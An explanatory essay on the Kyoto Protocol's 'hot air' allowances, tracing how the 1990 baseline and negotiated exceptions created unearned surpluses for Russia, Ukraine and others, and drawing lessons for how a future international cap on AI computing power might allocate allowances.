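# Baseline Years and Unearned Allowances: What the Kyoto Protocol's "Hot Air" Teaches About Compute Caps

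## Caps, allowances and reference dates

The Kyoto Protocol is a 1997 climate treaty in which industrialised countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions. For most of them, the limit was a percentage of their 1990 emissions. By 1997 the economies of Russia, Ukraine and several of their neighbours had collapsed, along with their emissions, so these countries received rights to emit far more than they were ever going to. Critics called the excess "hot air". The episode is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because researchers and some AI executives now propose limits on AI development, including limits on the computing power used for it. If governments ever divide a fixed total of computing power according to what each country or company held at some past date, they will have to choose that date, as Kyoto's negotiators did, and decide what to count and whom to credit for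 it.

### Sharing out a cap

A cap is a limit on the total amount of something that a group of countries or companies may emit, hold or use. An allowance is a right to one unit under that cap, such as the right to emit one tonne of gas or to hold or use one unit of computing power. In a cap-and-trade system, as Bornstein and Bedi explain in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a governing body hands out the allowances, punishes anyone who exceeds them and prevents anyone from creating new ones. Holders may sell allowances to each other or keep unused ones for a later period, which is called carry-over or banking. Companies that can cut cheaply do so and sell their spare allowances to companies that cannot, so the cuts happen where they cost least and the total stays under the cap.

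The governing body can auction the allowances or give them away. The carbon markets of the European Union, China, California and South Korea all give some away free, partly so that companies do not move to places with laxer rules. Giving them away requires a rule about who gets how many, and the simplest rule is grandfathering: free allowances in proportion to past use or holdings. Bornstein and Bedi write it as each company's past emissions multiplied by a factor smaller than one. The same rule in terms of shares is

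*allowance of party i = party i's share of the total at the reference date × the cap*

where the reference date is the past date or period whose figures decide the shares. (The two versions agree when the factor equals the cap divided by the total at the reference date.)

Suppose there are only two countries, A and B. At the reference date, A emitted 600 tonnes a year and B emitted 400. They agree to cap their combined emissions at 900 tonnes a year, a tenth below that total, and to divide the allowances according to their shares of reference-date emissions. A receives 60 percent, or 540 allowances, and B receives 40 percent, or 360. Between the reference date and the start of the cap, A's economy grows and B's goes into a slump unrelated to climate policy. The table shows the result. "Business as usual" means what each country would emit without a cap.

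| | Emissions at reference date | Allowances | Business as usual | Allowances minus business as usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 540 | 640 | −100 |
| B | 400 | 360 | 300 | +60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 940 | −40 |

A must cover 100 tonnes through cuts or purchased allowances. It can buy the 60 allowances that B does not need and cut the other 40 tonnes itself. Combined emissions are then 900 tonnes, as agreed, but the real reduction is 40 tonnes, not the 100 that the treaty appeared to require. If B had cancelled its 60 spare allowances, A would have had to cut the full 100 tonnes, and combined emissions would have been 840 tonnes.

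### Hot air and scarcity rent

B's 60 spare allowances are hot air, meaning allowances beyond what the holder would have used without the policy. A surplus can also be earned. If B had closed a coal plant to comply and saved another 20 tonnes, it would have had 80 allowances to sell and would have earned 20 of them. Telling hot air from earned allowances requires estimating business-as-usual emissions, which nobody can observe once a policy is in place.

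A windfall is any gain from an allocation that the recipient did nothing to earn. Hot air is one kind, and scarcity rent is another that is easier to overlook. Scarcity rent is the extra value that a good or an allowance has because a cap limits its supply. Suppose A can cut emissions for $10 a tonne, B has no cuts that cheap, and the price of an allowance settles at $10. B sells its hot air for $600. A uses all 540 of its free allowances rather than selling them, but they are still worth $5,400. If both countries had bought their allowances at auction, A would have paid $6,000 for the 600 it needs and $400 for its cuts, or $6,400 in all. With free allowances, it pays B $600 and spends $400 on its cuts, or $1,000 in all.

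Country A is still worse off than it would be with no cap, but some companies inside it may well be better off. Suppose A's government passes its free allowances on to its power stations. A station that burns coal uses up an allowance it could have sold for $10, so it treats the $10 as a cost and, if the market lets it, adds that cost to the price of electricity. Its customers then pay for allowances the station got free. A search for hot air alone would miss this gain, because no surplus appears in the accounts.

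Bornstein and Bedi's model of an AI company under a cap leads to the same conclusion in algebra, although they built it for another purpose, to show that a cap reduces computation. The company chooses how many operations, *x*, to run. More operations improve performance with diminishing returns (the shortfall in performance is 1/*x*ᵏ, where *k* is a positive constant), and each operation costs *a* in electricity, cooling and the like. With no cap, the company does best at

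*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1))

When each operation also uses up an allowance with a market price of *b*, the best choice falls to

*x* = (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1))

Neither expression includes the number of free allowances the company received. That number determines only whether the company buys or sells allowances, and each additional free allowance adds *b* to the company's payoff without changing its behavior.

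If *k* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.01, the company would run 10 units of computation without a cap and about 7.1 with one. If it receives 7.1 free allowances, it uses them all and has no hot air, but it still avoids a bill that a newcomer must pay. If it receives 12 free allowances, it sells 4.9. Of those, 2.9 come from computation it gave up, and the other 2 are hot air.

The model takes the price *b* as given, which is a serious limitation here because the price depends on how many allowances exist. If the total exceeds what everyone would have used anyway, and holders do not keep the surplus off the market, the price falls to zero and the company goes back to running 10 units. The proof that companies compute less under cap-and-trade therefore holds only if the cap is tight enough to give allowances a price, and enough hot air makes the cap too loose for that.

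### The Kyoto Protocol in outline

Governments adopted the Protocol in Kyoto in December 1997, and it took effect in February 2005. It set binding targets only for industrialised countries, on the ground that they were historically responsible for the greenhouse gases already in the atmosphere. The targets applied to a first "commitment period" from 2008 to 2012. Each country with a target received national allowances called assigned amount units (AAUs), each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. This unit converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Countries with spare AAUs could sell them to countries that were short. The United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada withdrew. All 36 countries that took part in full met their targets, nine of them by paying for reductions elsewhere. That record is weak evidence that the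 treaty cut emissions, because the largest falls came in the former Eastern Bloc in the early 1990s, before the treaty existed, and the 2008 financial crisis reduced emissions further.

Kyoto's allocation rule was a variant of the one above:

*assigned amount = target percentage × base-year emissions × 5*

Kyoto's term for the reference date is "base year." A country's allowance was its base-year emissions multiplied by its target percentage and by five, the number of years in the period. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year and had a target of 92 percent received 460 million assigned amount units (AAUs).

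Under the share rule, moving the reference date changes how allowances are divided but not how many there are. If the date for A and B moves to after B's slump, when A emitted 640 and B 300, the cap stays at 900, but A now receives about 613 allowances and B about 287. B no longer has any hot air, both countries are slightly short of allowances, and about 73 allowances, worth about $730, have moved from B to A. Provided the countries trade, total emissions are 900 with either date, so the choice of date only shifts money between them.

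Under Kyoto's rule there is no separate cap to hold fixed, because the cap is simply the sum of what the countries receive. Give A and B a target of 90 percent each. With the early date they receive 540 and 360, which makes 900. With the late date they receive 576 and 270, which makes 846, and the real reduction grows from 40 tonnes to 94. So the date decides both who gains and how much the treaty achieves. (This assumes that the percentages stay put when the date moves. B's negotiators would probably have asked for a softer one.)

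### What a compute cap would limit

The tonne is an obvious unit for a cap on carbon dioxide, but a cap on computing power could apply to the chips that factories make, the chips that companies and governments hold, or the operations run on those chips.

- **Chips made.** This is a limit on a yearly flow, so the reference date would be a year or more of past production. The history belongs to chip makers and the countries where they manufacture, unless the rule credits the buyers. Such a cap does not touch the installed base, meaning all the AI chips already delivered and in someone's hands. Whoever stocked up beforehand would own something newly scarce, and would collect scarcity rent without receiving a single allowance.
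- **Chips held.** This is a limit on a stock, and the reference date can be a single day. Someone has to take a census, an official count of the installed base on that day. A chip counts the same whether it is busy or idle.
- **Operations run.** This is the closest relative of emissions. The reference date would have to be a period, with usage records to match.

Whether a cap applies to holdings or operations can change how allowances are divided. Suppose one company owned 1,000 chips at the reference date and kept them busy 40 percent of the time, while another owned 500 of the same chips and kept them busy 80 percent of the time. The first company would get twice as many allowances as the second under a cap on holdings, but the same number under a cap on operations.

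Chips also differ in speed, so a count needs a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed, in 8-bit arithmetic, of an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. A chip twice as fast by this measure counts as 2 H100e. The unit ignores memory and hours of use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000.

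Unlike a tonne of gas, a unit of computing power also has a greater effect over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI system to a given level of ability falls to a third each year as methods improve. At that rate, after two years a fixed number of operations would achieve what took nine times as many at the reference date, so a constant cap would loosen in effect. Because the use of computing power has been growing fast, a reference date a few years back would leave most holders short of allowances, and scarcity rent would therefore probably be a larger windfall than hot air.

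Some limits do not involve shares. Scher and colleagues would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations, whoever conducts it. The start date of such a ban would still matter, because models already trained above the limit would remain in use, and their owners would have a product that no newcomer could lawfully make.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

No international cap on computing power is in force. Any such cap would have to centre on the United States and China, whose presidents have met twice this autumn. The Washington summit of 25 September ended without a binding agreement on AI, as Mills reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026). The two governments did agree to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, the two presidents agreed that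 humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and they are due to meet again in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Neither Washington's nor Beijing's current policy amounts to a shared cap. Washington restricts which chips China can buy but does not divide a total between the two countries. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and the executive who had proposed it concedes that a verifiable US–China limit may be out of reach (Hsiao, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, 2026). The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed later that month is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

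The proposals on the table differ in what they would limit:

- Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a treaty that combines the ban on large training runs with an inventory of AI chips.
- The AI Futures Project, a research group, recommends in *AI 2040: Plan A* a US–China deal that would delay superintelligence until 2040; a commenter on its announcement would rather see heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power.
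- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest US rules on how AI companies divide their computing power, for example at least 70 percent for serving outside users and 25 percent for safety work done in the open.
- Bornstein and Bedi propose free, tradable allowances for running AI models, though not for training them, with a formula based on current output instead of past use.
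- Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls for legislation with "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and rejects a pause.

If any of these grew into a US–China cap on total computing power, the two countries would have to agree on how to divide it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. Grandfathering by present holdings would do roughly that, because it would fix in law each country's rank on the reference date.

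## How Kyoto chose 1990 and which countries gained

Kyoto's negotiators took the 1990 baseline from the United Nations climate convention. The General Assembly opened talks on that convention with a resolution of 21 December 1990. When governments signed the convention in June 1992, 1990 was a recent year and an obvious point of comparison. The convention asked industrialised countries, including those of the former Eastern Bloc, to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. In 1995 governments agreed in Berlin that this was not enough and began to negotiate binding targets.

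*Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000), a history of the text commissioned by the convention's secretariat, reports that most proposals for the new treaty kept 1990 as the baseline. Canada, Iceland and Norway suggested averaging several years, and by the summer of 1997 delegates had a specific proposal to use 1988 to 1992. They dropped it that October, partly because emissions data from before 1990 were incomplete. Japan tried to introduce 1995 as the baseline instead. Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine ambassador who chaired the talks, was reluctant to discuss it because the year was one of the few points on which countries had agreed early, and he feared starting a new argument.

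None of these reasons concerns whether 1990 was a typical year. For the Soviet economies, it was close to a peak in emissions. *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations* (Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor, 2001) points out that their carbon dioxide emissions peaked in the late 1980s and dropped sharply in the early 1990s.

### What negotiators knew about the Soviet collapse

The delegates who met in Kyoto knew that emissions in Russia and Ukraine were already almost 30 percent below their 1990 level. Batruch (1998), in *"Hot Air" as Precedent for Developing Countries?*, describes a general belief in Kyoto that the slump was temporary and that some recovery would come before 2008, though nobody could say how much. The paper draws partly on a conversation with Michael Grubb, a climate policy researcher who attended the talks and called the extra allowances a "safety margin". Aldrich and Koerner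 (2012), in *Unveiling Assigned Amount Unit (AAU) Trades*, say more bluntly that Russian officials and foreign negotiators both knew Russia would earn a surplus.

*Time to Get Rid of All That Hot Air* (2010), a newsletter article from the environmental coalition Climate Action Network, attributes the surplus to an "erroneous calculation" of future emissions in Russia and eastern Europe. Both accounts can be right, because delegates knew how far emissions had fallen but not how long they would stay down. Emissions at 70 percent of the 1990 level in 1997 had to grow by about 2.8 percent a year to return to that level by 2010, the middle of the commitment period. Russia's emissions actually grew by roughly 1 percent a year from 1999 to 2007, according to *The Dead Souls* (Korppoo and Spencer, 2009).

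A full recovery by 2010 was therefore an optimistic but not absurd forecast. Victor and colleagues considered six scenarios for the region's energy use. In the scenario with high growth and heavy coal use, Russia and Ukraine used nearly all their allowances. In the middle scenario, which expert reviewers thought most likely, the two countries together had 1,117 million tonnes of carbon to spare over the five years.

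### How Russia and Ukraine got a target of 0 percent

Russia had argued that countries leaving central planning should be free to stay at 1990 emission levels until their income per head caught up with that of other industrialised countries. This argument had some legal basis, since the 1992 convention already allowed such countries "a certain degree of flexibility" in meeting their commitments.

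Other governments had spent two years looking for a formula that would give each country its own target. Australia wanted it to account for population growth and fossil fuel exports, Norway and Iceland wanted it to use emissions per head and the share of renewable energy, and Switzerland wanted it to use emissions per head alone. They never agreed, and Estrada concluded that countries would have to negotiate their own numbers. He gave them until 3 p.m. on 9 December 1997, two days before the conference ended. When no new official offers arrived, he wrote a list himself based on earlier pledges and what he had heard about each delegation's limits, aiming for the strongest total he could get.

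Estrada circulated the list that evening and suspended the meeting less than two hours later. Delegations, including ministers, then came to see him about their figures. At the final session he left the column of targets blank. Near the end he invited countries to bring their numbers to the podium, and the secretariat typed in whatever they handed over. Depledge records almost no debate, apart from Iceland's complaint that its target was unattainable and Luxembourg's request for a footnote. Only nine countries ended up with a different figure from the one in Estrada's draft. The table gives their targets, and the EU's for comparison, as percentage changes from base-year emissions.

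| | Estrada's draft | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | −8 | −8 |
| United States | −5 | −7 |
| Japan | −4.5 | −6 |
| Canada | −5 | −6 |
| Norway | +5 | +1 |
| Hungary, Poland | −8 | −6 |
| Russia, Ukraine | −5 | 0 |
| Australia | +5 | +8 |

Russia and Ukraine thus loosened their targets by five percentage points between one evening and the end of the conference. Estrada had hoped to announce a collective cut of 6 percent, but this change brought it back to 5 percent.

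Those five percentage points account for only a small part of the surplus. Victor and colleagues, who count only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, put Russia and Ukraine's combined 1990 emissions at 828 million tonnes of carbon. Five percent of that over five years is about 207 million tonnes, less than a fifth of the surplus in the middle scenario. If both countries had accepted the EU's 8 percent cut, about 70 percent of the surplus would have remained. With 1997 as the base year, a 0 percent target would have left them slightly short of allowances. Depledge's later article, *The "top-down" Kyoto Protocol?* (2022), attributes the surplus to lenient targets, which is partly right, but most of it came from the choice of 1990 as the base year.

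### Countries that obtained a different baseline

Although 1990 was never in serious danger as the general rule, it was open to negotiation for anyone with a good enough case. In 1996 the parties to the convention let Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania measure themselves against earlier years, from before their economies collapsed. In the summer of 1997 the United States proposed that no country should have a special base year in the new treaty. Poland and the EU wanted to carry the four exceptions over, and by the end of October the draft did so. At Kyoto delegates also left the door open for former communist countries that had not yet filed their first report under the convention, such as Ukraine. The resulting passage was the first that the whole conference provisionally agreed, at three minutes to nine in the evening of 3 December. (Gaps in the data from before 1990 had helped to rule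 out a multi-year average for everyone, but they did not stop these four.)

Emissions in the four countries' chosen base years were 15 to 17 percent higher than in 1990, according to Victor and colleagues. Poland's target was 94 percent of its base-year emissions. If those were 16 percent above the 1990 level, Poland could emit 0.94 × 1.16, or about 109 percent of its 1990 emissions. Its nominal 6 percent cut was thus a 9 percent increase from 1990, the base year most other countries used. For eastern Europe as a whole, the earlier base years turned a weighted target of −7 percent into one of +3.3 percent relative to 1990. On a 1990 total of 284 million tonnes of carbon, the difference is about 146 million tonnes over the five years.

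The Czech Republic wanted more, and proposed that any fall in emissions below 1990 levels by 2000 should count as a credit against later targets. Poland revived the idea in October 1997. Other governments rejected it. It would have given the post-communist countries allowances for emissions that had already disappeared, and further credit for the same reductions.

A second exception to the 1990 baseline covered three groups of industrial gases: hydrofluorocarbons, perfluorocarbons and sulphur hexafluoride. Emissions of these gases had risen in many countries since 1990, in part because hydrofluorocarbons were replacing chemicals that damage the ozone layer. On 8 December the United States proposed a 1995 baseline for them, mainly to satisfy Japan. Norway objected because it had already cut its emissions of these gases between 1990 and 1995, so the later baseline would have reduced its allowance.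 The United States then suggested letting each country choose either year, and the conference adopted this without further comment.

Letting countries choose their baseline year settled the dispute by raising the combined baseline. If one country emitted 100 units in 1990 and 80 in 1995, and another emitted 80 and then 100, their combined baseline is 180 in either year. If each country picks its own year, the combined baseline is 200. Any cap that governments build up from national figures has this weakness, including a cap on chips.

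Australia got the last concession, in the final meeting. It handed Estrada a sentence, indicated that other countries had agreed to it, and reminded him of it from the floor. He read it out and nobody objected. Most countries' baselines left out land use, but the sentence requires countries whose land use was a net source of emissions in 1990 to include emissions from land-use change, such as forest clearing, in theirs.

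The value of including land clearing in the base depends on what happens to clearing afterwards. Suppose a country emitted 400 units in 1990 from fuel, farms and factories and 100 from clearing land. With Australia's target of 108 percent, its allowance is 432 units a year if the base excludes clearing and 540 if the base includes it. If clearing emissions are included and then fall to 50 for any reason, the country can let its other emissions grow from 400 to 490, more than a fifth, and still comply. Russia benefited in the same way, from a high base-year figure followed by a fall that climate policy need not have caused.

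Several governments agreed to targets without knowing what they meant in tonnes. An earlier draft of the treaty had a column for each country's base-year emissions, but nobody had filled it in, and the final treaty lists only percentages. Ukraine accepted a freeze at its 1990 level before it had reported what that level was. More than three years after the agreement, the European Commission (2002) noted in a proposal that the EU's own base-year figures would not be final until after the treaty took effect.

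Disputes over the baseline year continued after Kyoto. When American legislators later drafted a climate bill with targets relative to 2005, Climate Action Network complained in *The Quagmire of Baseline Years* that the newer date made the American target look about as ambitious as the EU's and treated the emissions cuts others had made between 1990 and 2005 as irrelevant. Russia made a similar complaint about using any year after its economic collapse.

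### Germany and the EU's joint target

Germany's emissions also fell steeply after 1990, partly because industry in the former East Germany collapsed after reunification. The EU used this drop to meet a joint target, so Germany never became a large seller of allowances.

The EU insisted from the start on dividing whatever target it accepted among its 15 members, an arrangement that became known as the "EU bubble". In March 1997, when it was still proposing a 15 percent cut, its internal plan ranged from a 30 percent reduction for Luxembourg to a 40 percent increase for Portugal. Australia responded by proposing national targets that ranged from −30 to +40 percent. Critics accused the EU of double standards because it was also arguing that industrialised countries should all have the same target.

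The treaty gives every EU member state a target of −8 percent. The members redivided the total in June 1998, and the Council of the European Union made the new shares legally binding in its *Council Decision of 25 April 2002*. The European Commission says that the members' relative wealth guided the shares. The table gives the percentages from *Implementing the Kyoto Protocol in the European Community* (2004). The EU later converted the targets into tonnes, which makes it possible to calculate how much each group gave up or gained compared with a uniform 8 percent cut.

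| Member states | Target, percent change from base year | Allowances compared with a uniform −8 percent, million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | −21 | −160 |
| Luxembourg, Denmark, Austria, United Kingdom | −28, −21, −13, −12.5 | −51 |
| Belgium, Italy, Netherlands | −7.5, −6.5, −6 | +13 |
| Finland, France | 0, 0 | +51 |
| Sweden, Ireland, Spain, Greece, Portugal | +4, +13, +15, +25, +27 | +143 |

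The pluses and minuses nearly cancel because the group was redividing a fixed total. Germany supplied about three-quarters of the room that other members received, more than the five countries with permitted increases gained in total. If every member exactly met its target, the 14 countries other than Germany would together have to cut their emissions by only about 2.8 percent.

In economic terms this is close to what Russia was offering, since unused room in one country covered higher emissions in another. But Germany's partners paid nothing for that room, and no allowances had to be traded. The arrangement also drew less criticism as hot air because the bloc as a whole had to cut emissions to 8 percent below 1990 levels. The gain to Spain or Portugal was still partly a windfall, but it would not show up as surplus allowances in Germany's national account.

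Other countries limited the EU's use of this joint arrangement. At the request of Japan, the United States and their allies, the treaty fixes any such arrangement for the whole commitment period, even if the group's membership changes. The former communist countries that joined the EU in 2004 therefore kept their own targets and surpluses, and the older members could not add those surpluses to the joint total.

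### The dispute over hot air

Critics object that trading surplus allowances raises total emissions. A country that buys one from Russia can emit a tonne more than it otherwise could, while Russia emits no less. Climate Action Network's phrase for this was "you cannot cheat the atmosphere." The EU shared the worry for a while, and in 1999 it proposed limiting how much of its target a country could meet through trading. *Hot Air Trading under the Kyoto Protocol* (Woerdman, 2005) reports on an earlier survey of EU officials about that proposal. The vast majority said its main purpose was fairness, so that industrialised countries could not buy their way out of cutting emissions at home, with concern about hot air coming second.

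Batruch worried more about how poorer countries would react. If a temporary slump had earned Russia and Ukraine extra allowances, countries with lasting poverty could claim at least as much when their turn came to accept targets. They could add that they had done far less to cause the problem, since in 1988 developing countries emitted 0.87 tonnes of carbon per person, against 4.25 in the former communist countries. Batruch also gives the replies that the negotiators had meant the extra allowances to help countries through a temporary slump, and that developing countries already had a period with no limits.

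The Russian and Ukrainian governments, by contrast, saw nothing odd in having the same base year as everyone else, and they expected their economies to recover. Ukraine's deputy environment minister told Batruch that emissions would return to their earlier levels, and that Ukraine bore limited responsibility for past emissions because a foreign authority had dictated them. Russia's chief negotiator said in 2009 that the country's fall in emissions had "to a significant extent compensated for" emissions growth elsewhere. Korppoo and Spencer explain that the hardship of the 1990s left Russians feeling they were entitled to growth and recovery.

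Hardship is a good reason to let a country's emissions recover, but a weaker reason to let it sell the allowances it doesn't need. A 0 percent target without the right to sell would have protected Russia's recovery just as well, and its unused allowances would not have covered anyone's emissions.

To justify the right to sell, defenders need the other argument, that countries would not have agreed to a treaty without hot air. Woerdman makes the most careful case for it, using two distinctions. One is between formal and informal effectiveness. Woerdman considers a treaty formally effective if the countries together stay under the agreed total, which they can do while selling hot air. On this account, the sales conflict only with an informal, or "ethical", standard that countries should refrain from legal transactions that raise emissions. The label "ethical" understates the critics' objection,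 which is also about the physical effect of the sales. In the earlier example of countries A and B, selling B's surplus puts 60 more tonnes of gas into the air.

Woerdman's other distinction matters more. Critics judge hot air after the deal (*ex post*), taking the targets as given and asking what the surplus did to emissions. Woerdman suggests judging it from before the deal (*ex ante*), when the targets were still open and countries might have accepted only weaker ones, or none, without cheap allowances. The United States came to Kyoto offering to return to its 1990 level and left with a 7 percent cut, having secured emissions trading. Woerdman cites a model by the economist Jan-Tjeerd Boom in which, without the hot air, the United States would have accepted only a much looser limit, possibly looser by more than the volume of the hot air.

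That last possibility seems unlikely. Based on Victor and colleagues' figures for 1990, moving from a freeze to the Kyoto target reduced North America's allowed emissions by about 540 million tonnes of carbon over the five years, and those of the United States alone by somewhat less. That is around half of the Russian and Ukrainian surplus in their middle scenario. For the tighter target to offset the whole surplus, North America's target without hot air would have had to be about 8 percent above 1990 levels, looser than anything Washington had officially proposed. The result would be different if the alternative was no treaty at all, but then the defence depends on a guess about whether the talks would have collapsed.

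In March 2001 the United States withdrew from the treaty, dropping its commitment to a 7 percent cut in emissions. Russia and Ukraine kept the allowances that had helped secure that commitment.

### What Russia's ratification shows about the price of participation

The treaty could take effect only when at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. By 2003 the ratifiers accounted for 43.9 percent, according to *Political History of the Kyoto Protocol* (2003), and Russia's 17.9 percent would be enough to meet the requirement. With the United States out, no other country was large enough to do so. The choice of 1990 therefore increased both Russia's allowance and its bargaining power, because the allowance and the ratification rule were both based on Soviet-era emissions, from before Russia's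 economy shrank.

Russia used that weight in 2003, when it threatened not to ratify. Woerdman links the threat at least partly to the American withdrawal, which had removed a major buyer and lowered the price Russia could expect. By then the EU had given up its resistance to unlimited trading, for fear that Canada and Japan would follow the United States out. Now it hurried to pass its own emissions trading law, partly to assure Russia that it would still have buyers in Europe. In May 2004 the EU also settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Russia ratified later that year, which brought the treaty into force.

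Aldrich and Koerner state flatly that Russia's decision to ratify rested on the choice of 1990 as the base year. Russia seems very unlikely to have ratified a treaty that would have cost it money. Victor and colleagues predicted in 2001 that Russia and Ukraine would leave as soon as their surplus ran out, based on the Soviet Union's record of complying with environmental agreements only when it suited the country.

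Income from selling allowances explains less of Russia's decision to ratify. Russia ratified after the expected price had fallen, and by September 2009 it had not sold any allowances. Korppoo and Spencer suggest several reasons for the lack of sales, including ample oil and gas revenue, a lack of willing buyers, and legal obstacles to transferring state assets. They also mention Russian "disdain" for the treaty, because Moscow believed that others had broken their promises after it ratified. This implies that Russia had expected something besides the allowances.

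The evidence better supports a narrower version of the participation argument, in which Russia needed a target that would cost it nothing and the chance to sell was a bonus. How generous that target had to be depends on how much caution one thinks was reasonable for Russia. Under Estrada's original 5 percent cut, Russia and Ukraine would still have had a surplus in four of the six scenarios Victor and colleagues examined. In the scenario with the fastest emissions growth, they would have been short by about 195 million tonnes of carbon. A government that believed its own forecasts of recovery could reasonably have refused that risk. But an allowance large enough to cover the least likely case was bound to far exceed what would most likely be needed.

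Russia came to regard the allowances as its property. In 2009, before the Copenhagen talks on a successor treaty, Korppoo and Spencer thought Russia was unlikely to sign any agreement that took away the whole surplus.

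## Measuring how much of a surplus was unearned

Russia would have a better claim to its surplus if it had earned it through efforts to cut emissions. Whether it did cannot be determined from the official accounts alone, because they cover only the allowances a country received and the gases it emitted. Separating effort from luck also requires an estimate of what the country would have emitted without those efforts.

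### The calculation

The arithmetic uses three quantities for the same country and period: its allowances, its actual emissions and its business-as-usual emissions.

*surplus = allowances − actual emissions*

*hot air = max(0, allowances − business-as-usual emissions)*

*effort = business-as-usual emissions − actual emissions*

The "max" keeps hot air at zero when a country receives fewer allowances than it would have used. If a country does have hot air, the rest of its surplus is effort. (The formulas also work for a compute cap, with chips held or operations run in place of tonnes.) The steps are:

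1. Count the allowances the country originally received, ignoring later purchases and sales.
2. Subtract its actual emissions over the period to get the surplus.
3. Estimate its business-as-usual emissions, and state which policies the estimate leaves out.
4. Subtract that estimate from the allowances. A positive result is hot air.
5. If there is hot air, subtract it from the surplus to get the effort.

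In the earlier example, country B has a surplus of 80 allowances after closing a coal plant. 60 of them are hot air and 20 come from effort. Country A received 540 allowances and would have emitted 640 tonnes. If it buys B's 80 spare allowances and cuts 20 tonnes, it emits 620. Its surplus is −80 and it has no hot air, but it has made as much effort as B.

Mistakes are possible even in the first step. Point Carbon's market analysis, *Carry-over of AAUs from CP1 to CP2* (2012), put Germany's surplus at 489 million tonnes. The final emissions count from the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) secretariat, *Annual compilation and accounting report for Annex B Parties under the Kyoto* (2015), put it at 162 million. The figures differ partly because Point Carbon included credits bought from emission-cutting projects abroad.

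The third step is the hard one, because no one can observe what would have happened in the same country without the policy. An analyst who forecasts this before the policy starts has to guess how the economy will grow. Afterwards, the growth is known, but the analyst has to work out what the policy changed.

The percentage error is also larger for hot air than for the emissions estimate, because hot air is the difference between two larger numbers. Suppose B has 360 allowances and its business-as-usual emissions are estimated at 300 tonnes, with an uncertainty of 10 percent. Its emissions then lie between 270 and 330 tonnes, so its hot air is 60 tonnes but could be anywhere from 30 to 90, an uncertainty of 50 percent.

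### A forecast from before the commitment period

Victor and colleagues used six scenarios from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute in Austria, and the World Energy Council. The scenarios treat the former Soviet Union as one region, so the researchers assigned 63 percent of its emissions to Russia and 17 percent to Ukraine, in line with 1990 data.

The table gives the two countries' combined surplus for 2008–2012, counting only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Multiplying tonnes of carbon by 44/12, the ratio of the weight of a carbon dioxide molecule to that of its carbon atom, converts them to tonnes of carbon dioxide.

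| Scenario | Surplus, million tonnes of carbon | Surplus, billion tonnes of CO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A1: high growth, plentiful oil and gas | 130 | 0.5 |
| A2: high growth, heavy coal use | 12 | 0.04 |
| A3: high growth, shift to renewables and nuclear | 468 | 1.7 |
| B: middle course, moderate growth | 1,117 | 4.1 |
| C1: carbon tax, nuclear power fades out | 677 | 2.5 |
| C2: carbon tax, new nuclear technology | 703 | 2.6 |

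The largest surplus is more than 90 times the smallest. If the two countries' limits stayed at 1990 levels, the surplus could run out as early as 2011 in scenario A2 but would last until 2040 in scenario B. Only the first four rows are estimates of hot air alone, because scenarios C1 and C2 include a carbon tax that starts after 2000, and part of their surplus would come from efforts to cut emissions.

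Victor and colleagues valued the surplus at prices from $20 to $150 per tonne of carbon. In scenario B it was worth $22 billion to $170 billion over the five years, or $4 billion to $34 billion a year. By comparison, Russia earned about $10 billion from natural gas exports in 1997. In scenario A2 the surplus was worth at most about $1.8 billion. In C1 and C2 it might have been worth nothing, because the industrialised countries as a group would have emitted less than their targets allowed and few would have needed to buy allowances.

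Other forecasters at the time disagreed mainly about the Soviet economies. Scenario B implies that the whole former Soviet Union would emit about 275 million tonnes of carbon a year less than the Kyoto limits allowed. The US Energy Information Administration expected a gap of 324 million tonnes in 2010. It had raised its estimate as the recession continued and the region burned more gas and less coal than expected. A third group, which assumed a milder recession, expected 247 million.

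### Why the later count was twice as large

Campaigners later cited much higher numbers. Carbon Market Watch's *Bursting Kyoto's Hot Air Bubble (COP18 analysis)*, on the 2012 climate talks in Doha, gives almost 7 billion spare AAUs for Russia and 3 billion for Ukraine. The total is about 10 billion tonnes, compared with 4.1 billion in scenario B.

Some of the difference arises because the campaigners overestimated. Carbon Market Watch's *The Phantom Menace* (2012) used a 2010 projection that gave Russia 7.3 billion and grouped Ukraine with Belarus, whose Kyoto target had still not taken effect in 2015. The final UNFCCC figures are lower.

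| Million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | Base-year emissions | Allowances, 2008–2012 | Emissions, 2008–2012 | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 3,323 | 16,617 | 11,188 | 5,430 |
| Ukraine | 921 | 4,604 | 1,999 | 2,605 |
| Poland | 563 | 2,648 | 2,006 | 642 |
| Germany | 1,232 | 4,868 | 4,707 | 162 |

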